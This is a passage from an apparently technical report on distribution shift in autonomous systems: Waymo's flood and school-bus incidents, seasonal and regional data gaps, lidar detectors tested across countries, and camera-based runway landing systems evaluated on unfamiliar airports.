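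Waymo returned to San Antonio in September with faster alerts for heavy rain, better detection of floodwater and changes to navigation, as CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026) reported. It opened the service to everyone there on 14 October. These updates may be the final remedy, although neither CultureMap San Antonio nor KSAT's *Waymo launches fully autonomous ride-hailing service in San Antonio* (2026) calls them that. Better detection would address what happened in Atlanta more directly than the defect in the recall report, because in that case the car had detected the water.

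On 18 November heavy rain flooded parts of San Francisco. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) described a Waymo that stopped in front of water spouting from manholes and blocked one of the few passable lanes. CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* reported that a second car was disabled in a flooded part of Bayshore Boulevard.

| Place | What the car did | Where the fault probably lay |
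|---|---|---|
| San Antonio, 20 April | Detected water, slowed and drove in | Judging the depth, or choosing what to do |
| Atlanta, 20 May, open road | Drove in at normal speed | Detecting the water or judging its depth |
| Atlanta, 20 May, under a bridge | Took the lane with more water | Comparing the lanes |
| San Francisco, 18 November, Oak Street | Stopped and blocked a passable lane | Choosing where to stop |

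The Oak Street car made the opposite error to the one in San Antonio. Lowering the probability threshold at which a car stops will leave fewer cars in creeks but more blocking streets, some of which fire engines may need. Better estimates of water depth would reduce both errors, as would a rule that makes the car turn onto another road before it reaches the water.

European rules include weather limits in an automated driving system's approved ODD and require the vehicle to perform a minimum-risk manoeuvre when it reaches them, according to The Next Web's *Waymo opens driverless rides in Denver, San Diego and Tampa*. This works only if the car can detect that it has reached a limit, and the manoeuvre itself can block a road. Waymo has increasingly kept its cars away from these limits by pausing service. It paused San Francisco service after a flash flood warning at Christmas 2025, according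 to KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather*. On 23 November 2026 it stopped Bay Area service at 4 a.m., ahead of forecast storms, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026).

### How a road changes over a year

Seasons change a road slowly and in a known order. Snow has the most obvious effect, because it hides lane markings. A car with lidar and a stored map can still locate the lane from buildings and poles. But human drivers follow the ruts left by earlier cars, and three marked lanes may become two. For software that takes its lane from the map, the correct position on the same stretch of road has changed, which makes this a concept shift. Ploughed snow also narrows the road and pushes pedestrians off the pavement. Falling snowflakes reflect some of the lidar's light and appear as points in empty air.

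A tree in full leaf can hide a traffic sign or a child on the pavement from a vehicle's sensors. In November, fallen leaves lie on the road markings, and by January the bare branches expose house fronts and parked cars that were hidden in summer.

Low sun occurs all year, but it takes up more of the day in winter. In Denver, the sun is less than 20 degrees above the horizon for about a quarter of daylight at midsummer and for more than half at midwinter. It also sets at about 4:40 p.m. in December, during the evening commute, and at about 8:30 p.m. in June. Data from June therefore include low sun and heavy traffic, but rarely both at once during the evening commute.

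Water darkens asphalt and makes it reflective, so a car's headlights appear twice. When the road dries, salt lightens the asphalt and reduces its contrast with painted lines. Suppose a painted line reflects 50% of the light and clean asphalt 10%, a ratio of five to one. If a white film of salt raises the asphalt to 30%, the ratio falls below two to one. Spray also leaves salt on the lenses, so the sensors are affected as well as the road.

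### Six months of data

Suppose a developer collects data from 1 April to 30 September and the fleet then drives the same amount every day of the year. The data cover 183 days and miss the other 182, half the year, but many days in March and October are like days in April and September. If only November to February are really different, the fleet drives in unfamiliar conditions on 120 days, or 33% of the year.

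If a component fails in 1 of 10,000 encounters in the eight familiar months and 1 of 1,000 in the other four, its failure rate over the whole year would be about four times the rate in its tests, by the weighted average from the first section.

Counting days by condition shows more precisely what is missing. The figures below are invented, for a city with a winter roughly like Denver's:

| Condition | Days a year | Days in the April–September data | Share of the year | Share of the data |
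|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare trees | 150 | 20 | 41% | 11% |
| Sunset before 5:30 p.m. | 100 | 0 | 27% | 0% |
| Dried salt on the road | 40 | 0 | 11% | 0% |
| Snow or slush on the road | 25 | 2 | 7% | 1% |

The bare trees are a covariate shift that the developer can largely correct by counting each such day about 3.8 times when calculating the error rate. The early sunsets and the salt are support gaps, which weighting cannot fill. Weighting is less useful for snow than for bare trees because two snowy days in April are probably one storm. Ten thousand images from it would all show the same kind of snow on the same streets, with the same ploughs at work.

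If the developer waits until the following March, every row will be filled. A larger fleet would not shorten this six-month wait, because the cars would still encounter no snow in July. The developer can shorten it only by driving somewhere that is already cold.

Data from one winter may not represent other winters. Denver7 reported that Waymo prepared in Denver during a "not-so-snowy" season. If one winter in four brings heavy snow, one year of recording has a 75% chance of missing it, and three years have a 42% chance.

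### Preparing for snow

In July 2025 Waymo's director of product management, David Margines, told officials in Boston that the company had "not yet validated" its system for driverless operation in snow, according to Denver Gazette (2025). Three months later, Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) described how the company prepares. Its cars had driven tens of thousands of miles in snow in upstate New York, Michigan's Upper Peninsula and the Sierra Nevada. The software distinguishes snow, slush, ice and normal road surface, and lowers speed, acceleration and braking when it detects less grip. Heating elements and an automatic cleaning system keep the sensors clear. Engineers provoke slides on ice at closed test sites and simulate rarer events, such as the snowfall in New Orleans in the winter of 2024–25. The article contains no scores, so readers cannot tell how much worse the system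 detects pedestrians in snow than on a dry road.

In *Is Waymo ready for winter?*, Waymo's Chen says snowy conditions often make up less than 5% of the company's driving data, and the rarer ones a fraction of a percent. Developers can give such images more weight in training, but that does not create more test miles. Waymo estimates, from its comparison with human drivers, that a typical driver would have had about 1.2 crashes with serious or fatal injuries over 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, or one in 4.5 million miles. If Waymo had driven 50,000 miles in snow without such a crash, by the 3/n rule this would show only that its rate was below one in about 17,000 miles. Showing with 95% confidence that its rate in snow was below the Atlanta figure would take 13.5 million snowy miles without such a crash. Waymo drives more than 4 million miles a week, and if 1% of them were in snow, this would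 take about six and a half years.

Waymo can learn sooner from milder events, such as skids and hard braking, because they are far more frequent. PhillyVoice reported that the company was also learning how each city responds to snow, including road maintenance and closures, and adjusting how it charges its electric cars in the cold.

During the winter of 2025–26, the cars encountered lake-effect snow in the Midwest and freezing rain in the Northeast, according to Westword. Waymo had planned to open in Denver early in 2026 but opened in September. Denver averages about 56 inches of snow a year, against under five in Nashville, previously the coldest city Waymo served. Waymo didn't say at the opening whether the cars would drive in snow, and in late November it was still testing them in it, the Los Angeles Times reported. Opening in September gave the company a few weeks of mild weather before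 it had to decide. If snow or slush covers the roads on 25 days a year, as in the invented city above, an operator that stays off them loses about 7% of the year's service. It would lose far more by refusing to drive on dark winter afternoons, so it can suspend service on snow days but has to be ready for the rest of the season.

### Why waiting does not cover a flood

Floods do not come on fixed dates, so a fleet can drive many miles without meeting one. If a car meets an impassable flooded lane on a fast road once every 100 million miles on average, Waymo's 5.4 million miles in Atlanta up to March 2026 would have a 95% chance of including no such encounter. Even the 220 million driverless miles in the company's whole analysis, which covers five areas, would have an 11% chance of including none. A fleet driving 4 million miles a week would need 75 weeks to have a 95% chance of meeting one.

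One encounter can reveal a problem but is not enough to estimate an error rate. Collecting thirty encounters would take 3 billion miles, or about 14 years. Because floods come in clusters, those thirty would also provide less information than thirty independent ones. Waymo said that the storm that left one car needing recovery in Atlanta had also held up "a handful" of others that evening.

The location of the miles also matters. A million miles in Phoenix include few floods, whereas central Texas floods so often that people call it Flash Flood Alley. Pausing service during storms protects passengers but leaves the fleet with even less data on deep water. The company could collect that data by sending out human drivers in cars with the same sensors, but those drivers would then face the danger themselves.

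Developers can anticipate floods and stage them. A test track with a dip in the road, a few tankers of water and a 40-mile-per-hour approach would have reproduced the San Antonio encounter at little cost. The number of runs needed depends on how often the fault appears, which the recall report doesn't state. If the car drove into the water half the time, five runs would have had a 97% chance of showing the fault. If it did so once in a hundred times, engineers would have needed about 300 runs for a 95% chance, which would be more practical in simulation. If the fault was in the software's decision to drive on, the simulated water need not look realistic, because engineers can feed the planner a flooded lane directly and observe whether the car stops.

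## Waymo and school buses in Austin and Atlanta

An American school bus flashes red lights and swings a stop sign out from its left side when children get on or off, and the law generally requires other drivers to stop and wait until the signals end. In 2025 Waymo cars in Austin and Atlanta often slowed or stopped for these buses but then drove past while children could still be crossing. The mistake was comparable to the one in San Antonio, where the car that drove into the flood had detected the water.

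### From the Atlanta footage to the recall

On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo came out of a side street in Atlanta, to the right of a stopped school bus. It stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, near children who were getting off, and continued past the stop sign on the other side. After a media report, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on 17 October. According to the opening document, NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the fleet was driving about two million miles a week, which made earlier incidents of the same kind likely. Waymo's explanation was that the bus had partly blocked the way, EVMagz reported.

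Austin's school district could count illegal passes because it had installed cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024. A contractor filters the video, and the district's police mail a ticket to the owner of each offending car. By 19 November the district had recorded 19 illegal passes by Waymo cars since the school year began in August. Five came after Waymo wrote on 5 November that its software updates were in place, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The district demanded that Waymo stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it had fixed the problem. Topka (2025), who heads NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo in the email *School Bus Follow Up Austin* whether it would comply and whether it planned a recall.

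Waymo filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December but kept its cars on the road during school hours. It had installed new software on every affected car by 17 November and considered this fix sufficient. After the later flood recall, by contrast, it restricted where its cars could drive.

*Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reported that Austin recorded three more violations in December and another on 12 January, and that Atlanta's count rose from six to nine by late January. Austin's rate fell. The Texas Tribune (2026) put the total at 25 tickets in early March, so the district issued 19 in the first 13 weeks of the school year and 6 in the next 15, which included the Christmas holidays. None of the incidents led to a collision.

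Waymo said its cars performed better around school buses than human drivers. The district had issued more than 7,000 tickets to all drivers by the time Waymo had received 24, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* (2026). Waymo therefore received about 1 in 290 tickets, and its claim holds for Austin only if its cars accounted for a larger share than that of all encounters with stopped buses. NHTSA asked for the number of encounters, but Waymo's answer is not public. The district's police also said that about 98% of ticketed drivers did not get a second ticket that semester. Waymo's cars all run the same software, so a ticket to one car does not change how any of them drive until engineers correct the whole fleet.

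### What the transport safety board found

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and recommends improvements but can't enforce them, opened its own inquiry on 23 January 2026. Its preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes the violation of 12 January, which happened in clear daylight on a dry road with two through-lanes in each direction and no divider.

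An empty Waymo approached from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop for the bus, which had its red lights flashing and two stop signs out. Three other cars then passed the bus. The Waymo sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to remote assistance, the staff who advise the cars when the software is uncertain. A fourth car passed while the Waymo waited. An agent in Michigan replied "No", and the Waymo drove on while the bus's stop signs were still out, followed by another car.

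Human error and the software's uncertainty thus both contributed to this incident. The software had stopped the car for the right reason but could not tell, from a few metres away in daylight, whether the signals were on. It then accepted one wrong answer as permission to go. Requiring two independent confirmations before a car passes an extended stop sign would probably have kept it stationary. The NTSB expected the full inquiry to take 12 to 14 months, which would mean it ends in early 2027.

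On 6 November 2026 NHTSA closed its evaluation and opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a remedy worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo completed the update, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. The total number of incidents is confidential, according to the blog Bot Mutiny (2026), which cites the filing.

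Without the total and the period it covers, "most" is hard to interpret. Suppose 60% of the incidents came after the update. The fleet drove about 26 million miles before the update, from mid-August to 17 November 2025. If the count runs to November 2026, the fleet drove perhaps 120 million miles in school weeks after the update, and the incident rate would have fallen by about two-thirds. If the count stops in January 2026, the fleet drove only about 12 million such miles, and the rate would have more than tripled. Austin's falling number of tickets fits the longer period better, but the tickets cover one city, and NHTSA may have counted incidents that no bus camera recorded.

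### A software release or a new city

Waymo's software has features that keep a car from obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. On 20 August 2025 the company released a version with a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do, and most of the fleet had it by mid-September. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the recalled defect was that this version could classify a car waiting for a school bus as obstructing the bus or another priority vehicle, and make it drive on to clear the road. The remedy gives waiting for the bus precedence over clearing the road.

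This is an ordinary software defect by the test in the first section, because the road had not changed and the approved conditions had included buses with flashing lights since service began. A kind of shift did occur inside the software. The features that clear the road had worked with one set of predictions and then received another, much as a detector receives different images after a camera change. Testing each part separately could miss such a defect.

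Road testing could easily have missed the defect too. Waymo linked 12 citations between 25 September and 14 November to it, about one for every 1.2 million miles. At that rate, a release tested for a million miles would have had a more than 40% chance of producing no such incident. Most American schools are closed in June and July, so test drives before an August release would have encountered few school buses. More driving in term time exposed the defect, and a few hundred staged encounters with a borrowed bus might have exposed it earlier.

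The defect behind the recall does not explain all the incidents, and the unexplained ones are evidence for a geographic shift. By mid-November Austin had recorded 19 illegal passes of stopped school buses and Atlanta 6, but Waymo attributed only 12 citations to the defect. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* dates the first Atlanta incident to May, three months before the faulty release. Austin's incidents began in the first week of classes, when few cars can have had that release. Waymo had opened to the public in both cities only in 2025, so this was its first new school year there, and its service hours included the morning and afternoon bus runs.

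Bus equipment is the most plausible regional factor. In December Waymo brought two cars to Austin and tested them for four hours with seven buses from different manufacturers. It said it was collecting data on "various light patterns and conditions", which suggests that its engineers suspected a problem with recognising the signals. The car's question on 12 January also suggests such a problem.

Road layout may have contributed in Atlanta, where the car approached from the side of the bus that has no stop sign. State law is a weaker explanation. California, where Waymo is based, lets oncoming drivers pass a stopped school bus on a road with two or more lanes in each direction, while Texas requires them to stop unless the road is divided. Software that applied California's rule on the Austin street would have driven past the bus, but the car stopped, so it was evidently not applying that rule.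 In December 2025, NHTSA asked in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) whether Waymo's approach to school buses varied by location. The answer is not public.

The fact that the reports come from two cities is also weak evidence of a local cause, because Austin has a camera on every bus and districts without cameras have no comparable count. The documents support a software defect as the cause of about half of the cases known by mid-November 2025. They support no single cause for the rest, although difficulty reading the signals is the most likely cause after the update.

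### How one region differs from another

A company that moves into a new region encounters several kinds of shift at once:

| Difference | Example | Kind of shift |
|---|---|---|
| Signs | Red-bordered warning triangles in Europe, for a detector trained on America's yellow diamonds | Support gap |
| Signals | A flashing green light gives a protected left turn in Ontario but marks a pedestrian-controlled crossing in British Columbia | Concept shift |
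| Road geometry | More roundabouts and narrower lanes | Covariate shift, or a support gap if the data contain no roundabouts |
| Vehicle sizes | Shorter cars in Germany than in the United States | Covariate shift, and concept shift for cars that are partly hidden |
| Vehicle types | Auto-rickshaws in India | Support gap for a detector trained in Europe |
| Behaviour | Motorcycles riding between lanes of slow traffic | Covariate shift for detection, concept shift for prediction |
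| Side of the road | Traffic on the left in London and Tokyo | Covariate shift for detection, concept shift for choosing a lane |
| Law | Oncoming traffic and school buses in California and Texas | Concept shift |

Behaviour and the side of the road appear under two kinds of shift because the parts of the software have different tasks. The detector should label a motorcycle between two lanes as a motorcycle in any city. The prediction software has to predict where the motorcycle will go next, and the correct prediction differs between a city where riders commonly squeeze through and one where they queue.

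Vehicle size causes a concept shift only when the sensor doesn't detect the whole car. If a lidar's laser hits only the rear, it can measure identical points for a car 3.9 metres long and one 4.7 metres long. The network then has to estimate the length from its training data, and the best estimate depends on the country.

A new city rarely brings a concept shift alone, since the streets also look different. Developers can remove much of the concept shift by making location an input. The software can then look up the Texas rule in Texas, so the same street scene has one correct answer per state. A state without an entry becomes a support gap, which ordinary software can detect by checking the list of covered states. This works for written law but much less well for local driving habits, which nobody lists.

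### Training in one country and testing in another

*Train in Germany, Test in The USA* (2020), by Wang, Chen and colleagues, is the best-known experiment on geographic transfer. They trained lidar-based car detectors on one public data set and tested them on others, using KITTI, recorded around Karlsruhe, and several from American cities, among others. Accuracy fell drastically, mainly because the cars differed in size between data sets.

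A common scoring rule accepts a detection only if the predicted box and the true box share at least 70% of their combined volume. A typical car in KITTI, which was recorded in Germany, is about 3.9 metres long, 1.6 metres wide and 1.56 metres high. A typical car in Waymo's public data set, recorded in the United States, is about 4.7 by 2.1 by 1.7 metres. If a detector draws a box of the Waymo size, perfectly centred, around a car of the KITTI size, the overlap is 9.7/16.8, or 58%, and the detection counts as an error.

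The correction that Wang and colleagues proposed needs only the average car size in the new region. They took each labelled car in the training data, scaled its box and the lidar points inside it towards that average, and trained the detector further on the altered scenes. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2021) later compared this correction with other methods in *ST3D*. The table gives their average precision for cars, as a percentage, under the 70% rule:

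| Training data | Test data | No correction | Corrected for car size | Trained on data from the test location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo (American cities) | KITTI (Karlsruhe) | 27.5 | 59.2 | 73.5 |
| nuScenes (Boston and Singapore) | KITTI (Karlsruhe) | 17.9 | 21.2 | 73.5 |
| Waymo (American cities) | nuScenes (Boston and Singapore) | 17.2 | 18.6 | 34.9 |

The size correction recovers 69% of the loss in the first row but less than a tenth in the other two, probably because the sensors differ as well. Waymo's main lidar and KITTI's scan with 64 laser beams, while the one in nuScenes has 32 and returns far fewer points from each car. The finding about vehicle size therefore holds when the lidars are similar, and someone comparing two data sets can mistake the effect of a different sensor for the effect of a different country.

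Yang, Shi and colleagues also had the detector label the German recordings and retrained it on its most confident labels. Combined with the size correction, this raised the score in the first row to 73.4, about the same as that of a detector trained on German labels. Unlabelled local recordings can therefore be enough for a familiar object such as a car. They help less with an object the detector has never learned, because it produces no confident labels for it.

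Overlap between training and test locations can also inflate scores within a single city. In *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2024), Lilja and colleagues examined networks that draw lane lines and kerbs from live sensor data. More than 80% of the test samples in nuScenes lay within 5 metres of a place in the training data, so a network could score well by memorising the street. When the training and test streets were separated, some methods lost more than 45 points of mean average precision. Testing on familiar streets will therefore underestimate the loss in a new city.

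In the Mercedes-Benz simulation described earlier, detectors lost much of their accuracy when only the camera positions changed. An operator that keeps the same sensors when it enters a new city avoids that part of the loss, so the table probably overstates the total loss it would face.

The British company Wayve, which trains a neural network to drive mainly from camera images, reported a more direct test in 2025. Its system had been trained mostly in Britain, and about 500 hours of additional American driving, collected over eight weeks, brought its performance in the United States close to the British level. Wayve measured this performance itself, with a safety driver on board. The result describes everyday driving, for which 500 hours is a lot of data, but it is very little for rare events. At 25 miles an hour, 500 hours is 12,500 miles. Waymo has said that its cars meet "thousands" of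 school buses a week. If that means 4,000 in two million miles, Wayve's cars would have met about 25. Even if they handled all 25 correctly, the 3/n rule would only show that the error rate is below 12%.

### Preparing for a new city, and who checks

Waymo usually enters a city in stages. People first drive the cars to map the streets. The software then drives with a specialist at the wheel, then carries employees without a specialist, and finally carries the public. In Tokyo, its first city with traffic on the left, local taxi drivers began the manual stage in 2025. The company says it trains its software in simulations of difficult situations and learns from recorded drives.

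The stages are well suited to finding common differences, such as an unusual junction that every car passes daily. Comparing images can help direct the search. Xu reduces each image to a few numbers and uses a statistical test to check whether two sets of images come from the same distribution. Such a test could compare images from two cities and flag unfamiliar streets before any car drives there without a human. It can't detect a difference in the law or predict that a remote agent will misread a bus, because it compares only images.

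Operators can stage rare encounters, but they need many of them to show that the error rate is low. If two cars had each made a run every three minutes in the four-hour test in Austin, they would have completed 160 runs. Even with no errors, that would have shown only that the error rate was below about 2%. The district's transport director said two or three more violations followed the test.

Waymo faces few outside checks before a launch. It needs no federal approval, and Texas has barred its cities from regulating autonomous vehicles since 2017. From the end of May 2026, the state requires an authorisation, for which the company itself certifies in writing that its vehicles can obey traffic law. The state does not require a test with a school bus.

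Most independent evidence about self-driving cars becomes available only after they are deployed. Austin has kept a public record of problems with them since 2023 and had listed 230 by March 2026, including cars blocking traffic and ignoring police directions. The school-bus violations do not appear in crash statistics, the evidence Waymo cites most often, because no car hit anyone. Bus cameras, which the district had installed to catch human drivers, recorded the violations.

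## A landing system at an airport it was not trained on

A landing system that uses a camera to work out where the aircraft is relative to the runway may have to operate at an airport where nobody has recorded any images for it. Waymo, by contrast, drives its cars in a new city for months before they carry passengers there. Airliners can already land automatically, usually by following radio beams from the ground, but Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues (2025) point out in *LARD* that the installations are expensive and that automatic landings reduce the number of aircraft an airport can handle. Satellite positioning needs no equipment at the airport, but jamming or false signals can make it useless. A camera needs neither radio beams nor satellite signals, but its software must recognise the runway.

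### From a picture to a position

The Swiss company Daedalean built a camera-based landing system for small aircraft and analysed it in a joint project with the FAA. The project report, *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo et al., 2021), describes how the system works. A camera takes six pictures a second, each 4,096 by 3,000 pixels. A neural network draws a box around every runway in the picture, and ordinary software tracks the boxes from one picture to the next. The pilot or the flight plan selects one runway.

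The software then crops an area three times the size of the box, resizes it to 128 by 128 pixels and passes it to another network, which locates the runway's outline. Many designs look for the four corners. Daedalean decided against using corners alone, because trees can hide them and a small error in one can cause a large error in position. Its network instead estimates six numbers, including the point where the runway's edges would meet on the horizon, the angle between the edges, and the distance in the image from that meeting point to the threshold, the line where the runway begins.

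Six numbers are enough to calculate the camera's position and orientation, except for the scale. A narrow runway nearby can look the same as a wide one far away, so the software looks up the runway's actual width in an onboard database. This step uses geometry and no machine learning.

### How a few pixels become hundreds of metres

A small error in the runway's measured width causes a larger error in the calculated distance when the aircraft is farther away. *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) simulates a camera with 1,024 pixels across a 60-degree view, which gives a focal length of 512/tan 30°, or 887 pixels. A runway 45 metres wide at distance Z then appears 887 × 45/Z pixels wide, which is 13.3 pixels at 3 kilometres. If the network underestimates the width by two pixels, the software calculates a distance of 887 × 45/11.3, or about 3,530 metres, which is more than half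 a kilometre too far.

| True distance | Width in the picture | Calculated distance if 1 pixel too narrow | Calculated distance if 2 pixels too narrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 m | 39.9 pixels | 1,026 m | 1,053 m |
| 3,000 m | 13.3 pixels | 3,244 m | 3,531 m |
| 6,000 m | 6.7 pixels | 7,062 m | 8,580 m |

The error grows roughly with the square of the distance. A camera with four times as many pixels across the same view would cut the position error caused by a two-pixel mistake at 3 kilometres to about 120 metres. Software that also uses the runway's known length can estimate position more accurately than this calculation suggests. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues, 2026) also finds that errors above two pixels can move the estimated position by hundreds of metres, mainly along the approach.

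Height relative to the correct approach path is much less sensitive. Two pixels of vertical error change the viewing angle by about 0.13 degrees, or 7 metres of height at 3 kilometres. An error in scale does not affect this angle, because software that places the aircraft 10% too far away also places it 10% too high. The Daedalean team saw this on a test flight at Vero Beach, Florida. The runway width in the database was slightly wrong, so the system underestimated both distance and height, but the approach angle stayed within 0.3 degrees of the satellite measurement.

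### Passing the uncertainty on to guidance

A landing system also has to report how far off its estimate may be. Daedalean runs four copies of the outline network, each trained from a different random starting point. Each copy gives an estimate and a standard deviation. The combined variance is the average of the four variances plus the variance of the four estimates. Disagreement among the copies indicates that the picture is unfamiliar, and it increases the combined variance. If the copies put the threshold at 98, 100, 100 and 102 pixels from the meeting point, each with a standard deviation of 2, the combined standard deviation is √(4 + 2), or about 2.4 pixels. If the estimates were 80, 95, 105 and 120, with the same individual standard deviations, it would be √(4 + 212.5), or about 15 pixels.

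A filter then weighs each new position against the one it predicts from the aircraft's earlier movement. In a simplified version for distance alone, suppose the filter predicts 3,000 metres with a standard deviation of 50 metres, and a new picture gives 3,531 metres with a standard deviation of 250 metres. The filter gives the new value a weight of 50²/(50² + 250²), about 4%, and moves its estimate by 20 metres. If the networks wrongly gave a standard deviation of 50 metres, the weight would be one half and the estimate would move by 266 metres. The safety of the guidance therefore depends on how accurately the networks estimate their own errors. The filter also assumes that errors vary randomly from picture to picture. If a network makes the same error on an unusual threshold in all 540 pictures of a 90-second approach, averaging doesn't reduce it.

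### What differs between airports

The runways in Daedalean's Florida flights were 19 to 46 metres wide. The system takes the width from its database, so an unfamiliar width does not by itself make the geometry wrong. However, an error in the database width causes a proportional error in the distance, so a width that is 5% too small makes the distance 5% too small.

Runway slope affects the height estimate. If a runway rises by 1% away from the aircraft, the camera views its surface at an angle about 0.57 degrees steeper than if it were level. Software that assumes a level runway would calculate an angle of 3.57 degrees on a 3-degree approach and place the aircraft 30 metres too high at 3 kilometres. A pilot who descended to correct this apparent error would fly too low. The database therefore lists the slope too.

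Runway markings follow international standards, but not every runway has the full set. The threshold usually has a row of parallel stripes, known as the piano, with more stripes on wider runways. A small runway may have only a centreline and a number. The LARD data sets exclude runways without a piano.

A runway can be hard to distinguish from its surroundings, and other features can look like a runway. On a flight between two Florida airports, the Daedalean system briefly tracked a river whose two bridges looked like the ends of a runway. A pale concrete runway in a desert contrasts less with the ground around it than a dark asphalt runway in grass. Many large airports have parallel runways, which look nearly alike from a distance. Runway lights, which matter most at dusk, also differ between runways, and airports replace them over the years.

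Most of these differences are covariate shifts. A runway without a piano (the striped threshold marking) is a support gap for a detector trained on LARD. If an airport moves a threshold and the database is not updated, this causes a concept shift.

### How the LARD images are made

The LARD data set, first released in 2023 by Airbus, the French aerospace laboratory ONERA and partner organisations, addresses the shortage of public pictures taken from landing aircraft. Its software picks a runway and random aircraft positions around a normal approach. Google Earth Studio, a tool that renders satellite imagery in three dimensions, then produces the view from each position. Once a person has marked the runway's corners, the software can label any number of images by calculating where the corners appear from their coordinates and the camera's position.

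The training set has 14,433 images from 32 runways at 16 airports. The test set has 2,221 synthetic images from 79 runways at 40 other airports, and 103 hand-labelled real images.

LARD 2.0 is much larger. Bougacha and colleagues began with the 300 busiest airports in the world and dropped those with poor satellite images, which left 260 airports with close to 980 runways. They rendered the same positions in Google Earth Studio, the satellite layers of Bing Maps and ArcGIS, and the flight simulators X-Plane and Flight Simulator. After removing faulty images, they had about 110,000. Half the airports are for training and half for testing, so no test runway appears in the training images.

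Runway positions often differ by a few metres between sources, and by more where an airport has renewed its markings. From 280 metres away, a 3-metre error in the database would shift a corner's label by almost 10 pixels. The team therefore placed a virtual camera directly above every threshold in every source, trained a detector to find the piano (the painted threshold stripes) and calculated the corners from it.

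The approach positions come from an ODD that consists almost entirely of numbers. The table compares it with the first LARD and with Daedalean's system:

| Parameter | LARD | LARD 2.0 | Daedalean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 150–5,560 m | 280–6,000 m | 560–3,700 m |
| Approach angle | 2.2–3.8° | 1.8–5.2° | 2.5–8° |
| Sideways angle | up to 4° | up to 3° | up to 5° |
| Bank | up to 10° | up to 30° far out, 10° near the runway | up to 30° |
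| Light and weather | Clear daylight | Clear weather, no night images | Daylight, sun above 5°, visibility of at least 4 km |

In LARD 2.0, the permitted bank angle depends on the distance from the runway, because an aircraft may still be turning at 5 kilometres but should be nearly level at 2. Under European guidance, an ODD should record this kind of dependency between parameters.

Bougacha and colleagues draw the approach angle uniformly between 1.8 and 5.2 degrees, so only about 18% of images fall within 0.3 degrees of the usual 3-degree path, where airliners spend nearly all their approaches. This helps find weaknesses at the edges of the range, but the average score does not describe an ordinary landing. The choice of airports has the opposite effect, since the busiest airports tend to have long, wide and well-marked runways. A test on them gives little evidence of how the system would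 perform at a small regional airfield.

### Scores on unfamiliar runways

A YOLO detector trained on LARD 2.0 reached an mAP of 0.97 on the test airports when a box counted as correct if it overlapped the true box by at least half. When Bougacha and colleagues averaged over stricter overlaps as well, it reached 0.70. Much of this difference comes from the small size of the target. If a box around a runway 7 pixels wide is one pixel too far to the side, the overlap is only 6/8, or 75%. A loose box does little harm in this step because the software cuts out a larger area anyway. All the test airports were new to the detector, so these scores don't measure how much accuracy it lost compared with familiar airports.

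Valentin and colleagues measured the next step on the same data set. Their network finds the four corners in a crop of 224 by 224 pixels. They trained one version from random values and another that had already learned from general photographs, and repeated each training five times. The table gives the corner error in pixels:

| Network | Median, training images | Median, test images | Mean, training images | Mean, test images |
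|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained on general photographs | 1.3 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 4.4 |
| Trained from random values | 1.5 | 3.2 | 1.7 | 7.4 |

The two networks performed almost equally well on the training images, but the performance of the one trained from random values fell far more on the test images. The mean error rises faster than the median because some images have very large errors. Valentin and colleagues attribute these to runways that are partly hidden or outside the picture. Some of the loss would probably also occur with new pictures of the training airports, since a network can memorise individual images, so the table gives an upper estimate of the loss caused by the change of airport.

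Daedalean's figures separate the two effects, and they come mostly from real flights. The company first worked with regulators in Europe, where it studied with EASA how to assure neural networks from July 2019 to March 2020, using landing guidance as the example. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, summarise the main result, a W-shaped development process. It adds steps for data, training and verification of the trained model to the usual V, in which engineers break requirements down and then verify each level. EASA later included the landing system as a worked example in its machine-learning guidance. The FAA project applied the process to the flying prototype between September 2020 and September 2021.

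By then Daedalean had over 200,000 labelled real images and 30,000 synthetic ones from 14 airports. It held back some images from training in different ways and measured the error in the distance from the meeting point to the threshold:

| Images held back from training | Median error (pixels) | 95% of errors below (pixels) | Errors within one reported standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pictures from landings used in training | 1.6 | 18.3 | 76% |
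| Whole landings at Buochs, Switzerland | 1.1 | 31.9 | 80% |
| Whole landings at Valkaria, Florida | 1.8 | 12.9 | 63% |
| Whole landings at Brno, Czech Republic | 5.8 | 51.6 | 28% |
| Runways entirely absent from training | 17.3 | 312.5 | 27% |

On unfamiliar runways, the median error was about eleven times as large as on random pictures from the training landings. The networks also underestimated their errors. Only 27% of errors fell within one reported standard deviation, compared with about 68% expected if errors follow a normal distribution and the reported margins are right. The typical error was therefore about three times what the networks reported, and the filter would have given the bad estimates too much weight. Brno had nearly the same problem, although the training data included other landings there.

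These are example figures from about a quarter of the way through a full training run, and the final network may have done better. They may also describe a single copy of the network, in which case disagreement among all four copies would have widened the margins. The project did not collect a separate final test set, so results on the held-back images are the best available measurement.

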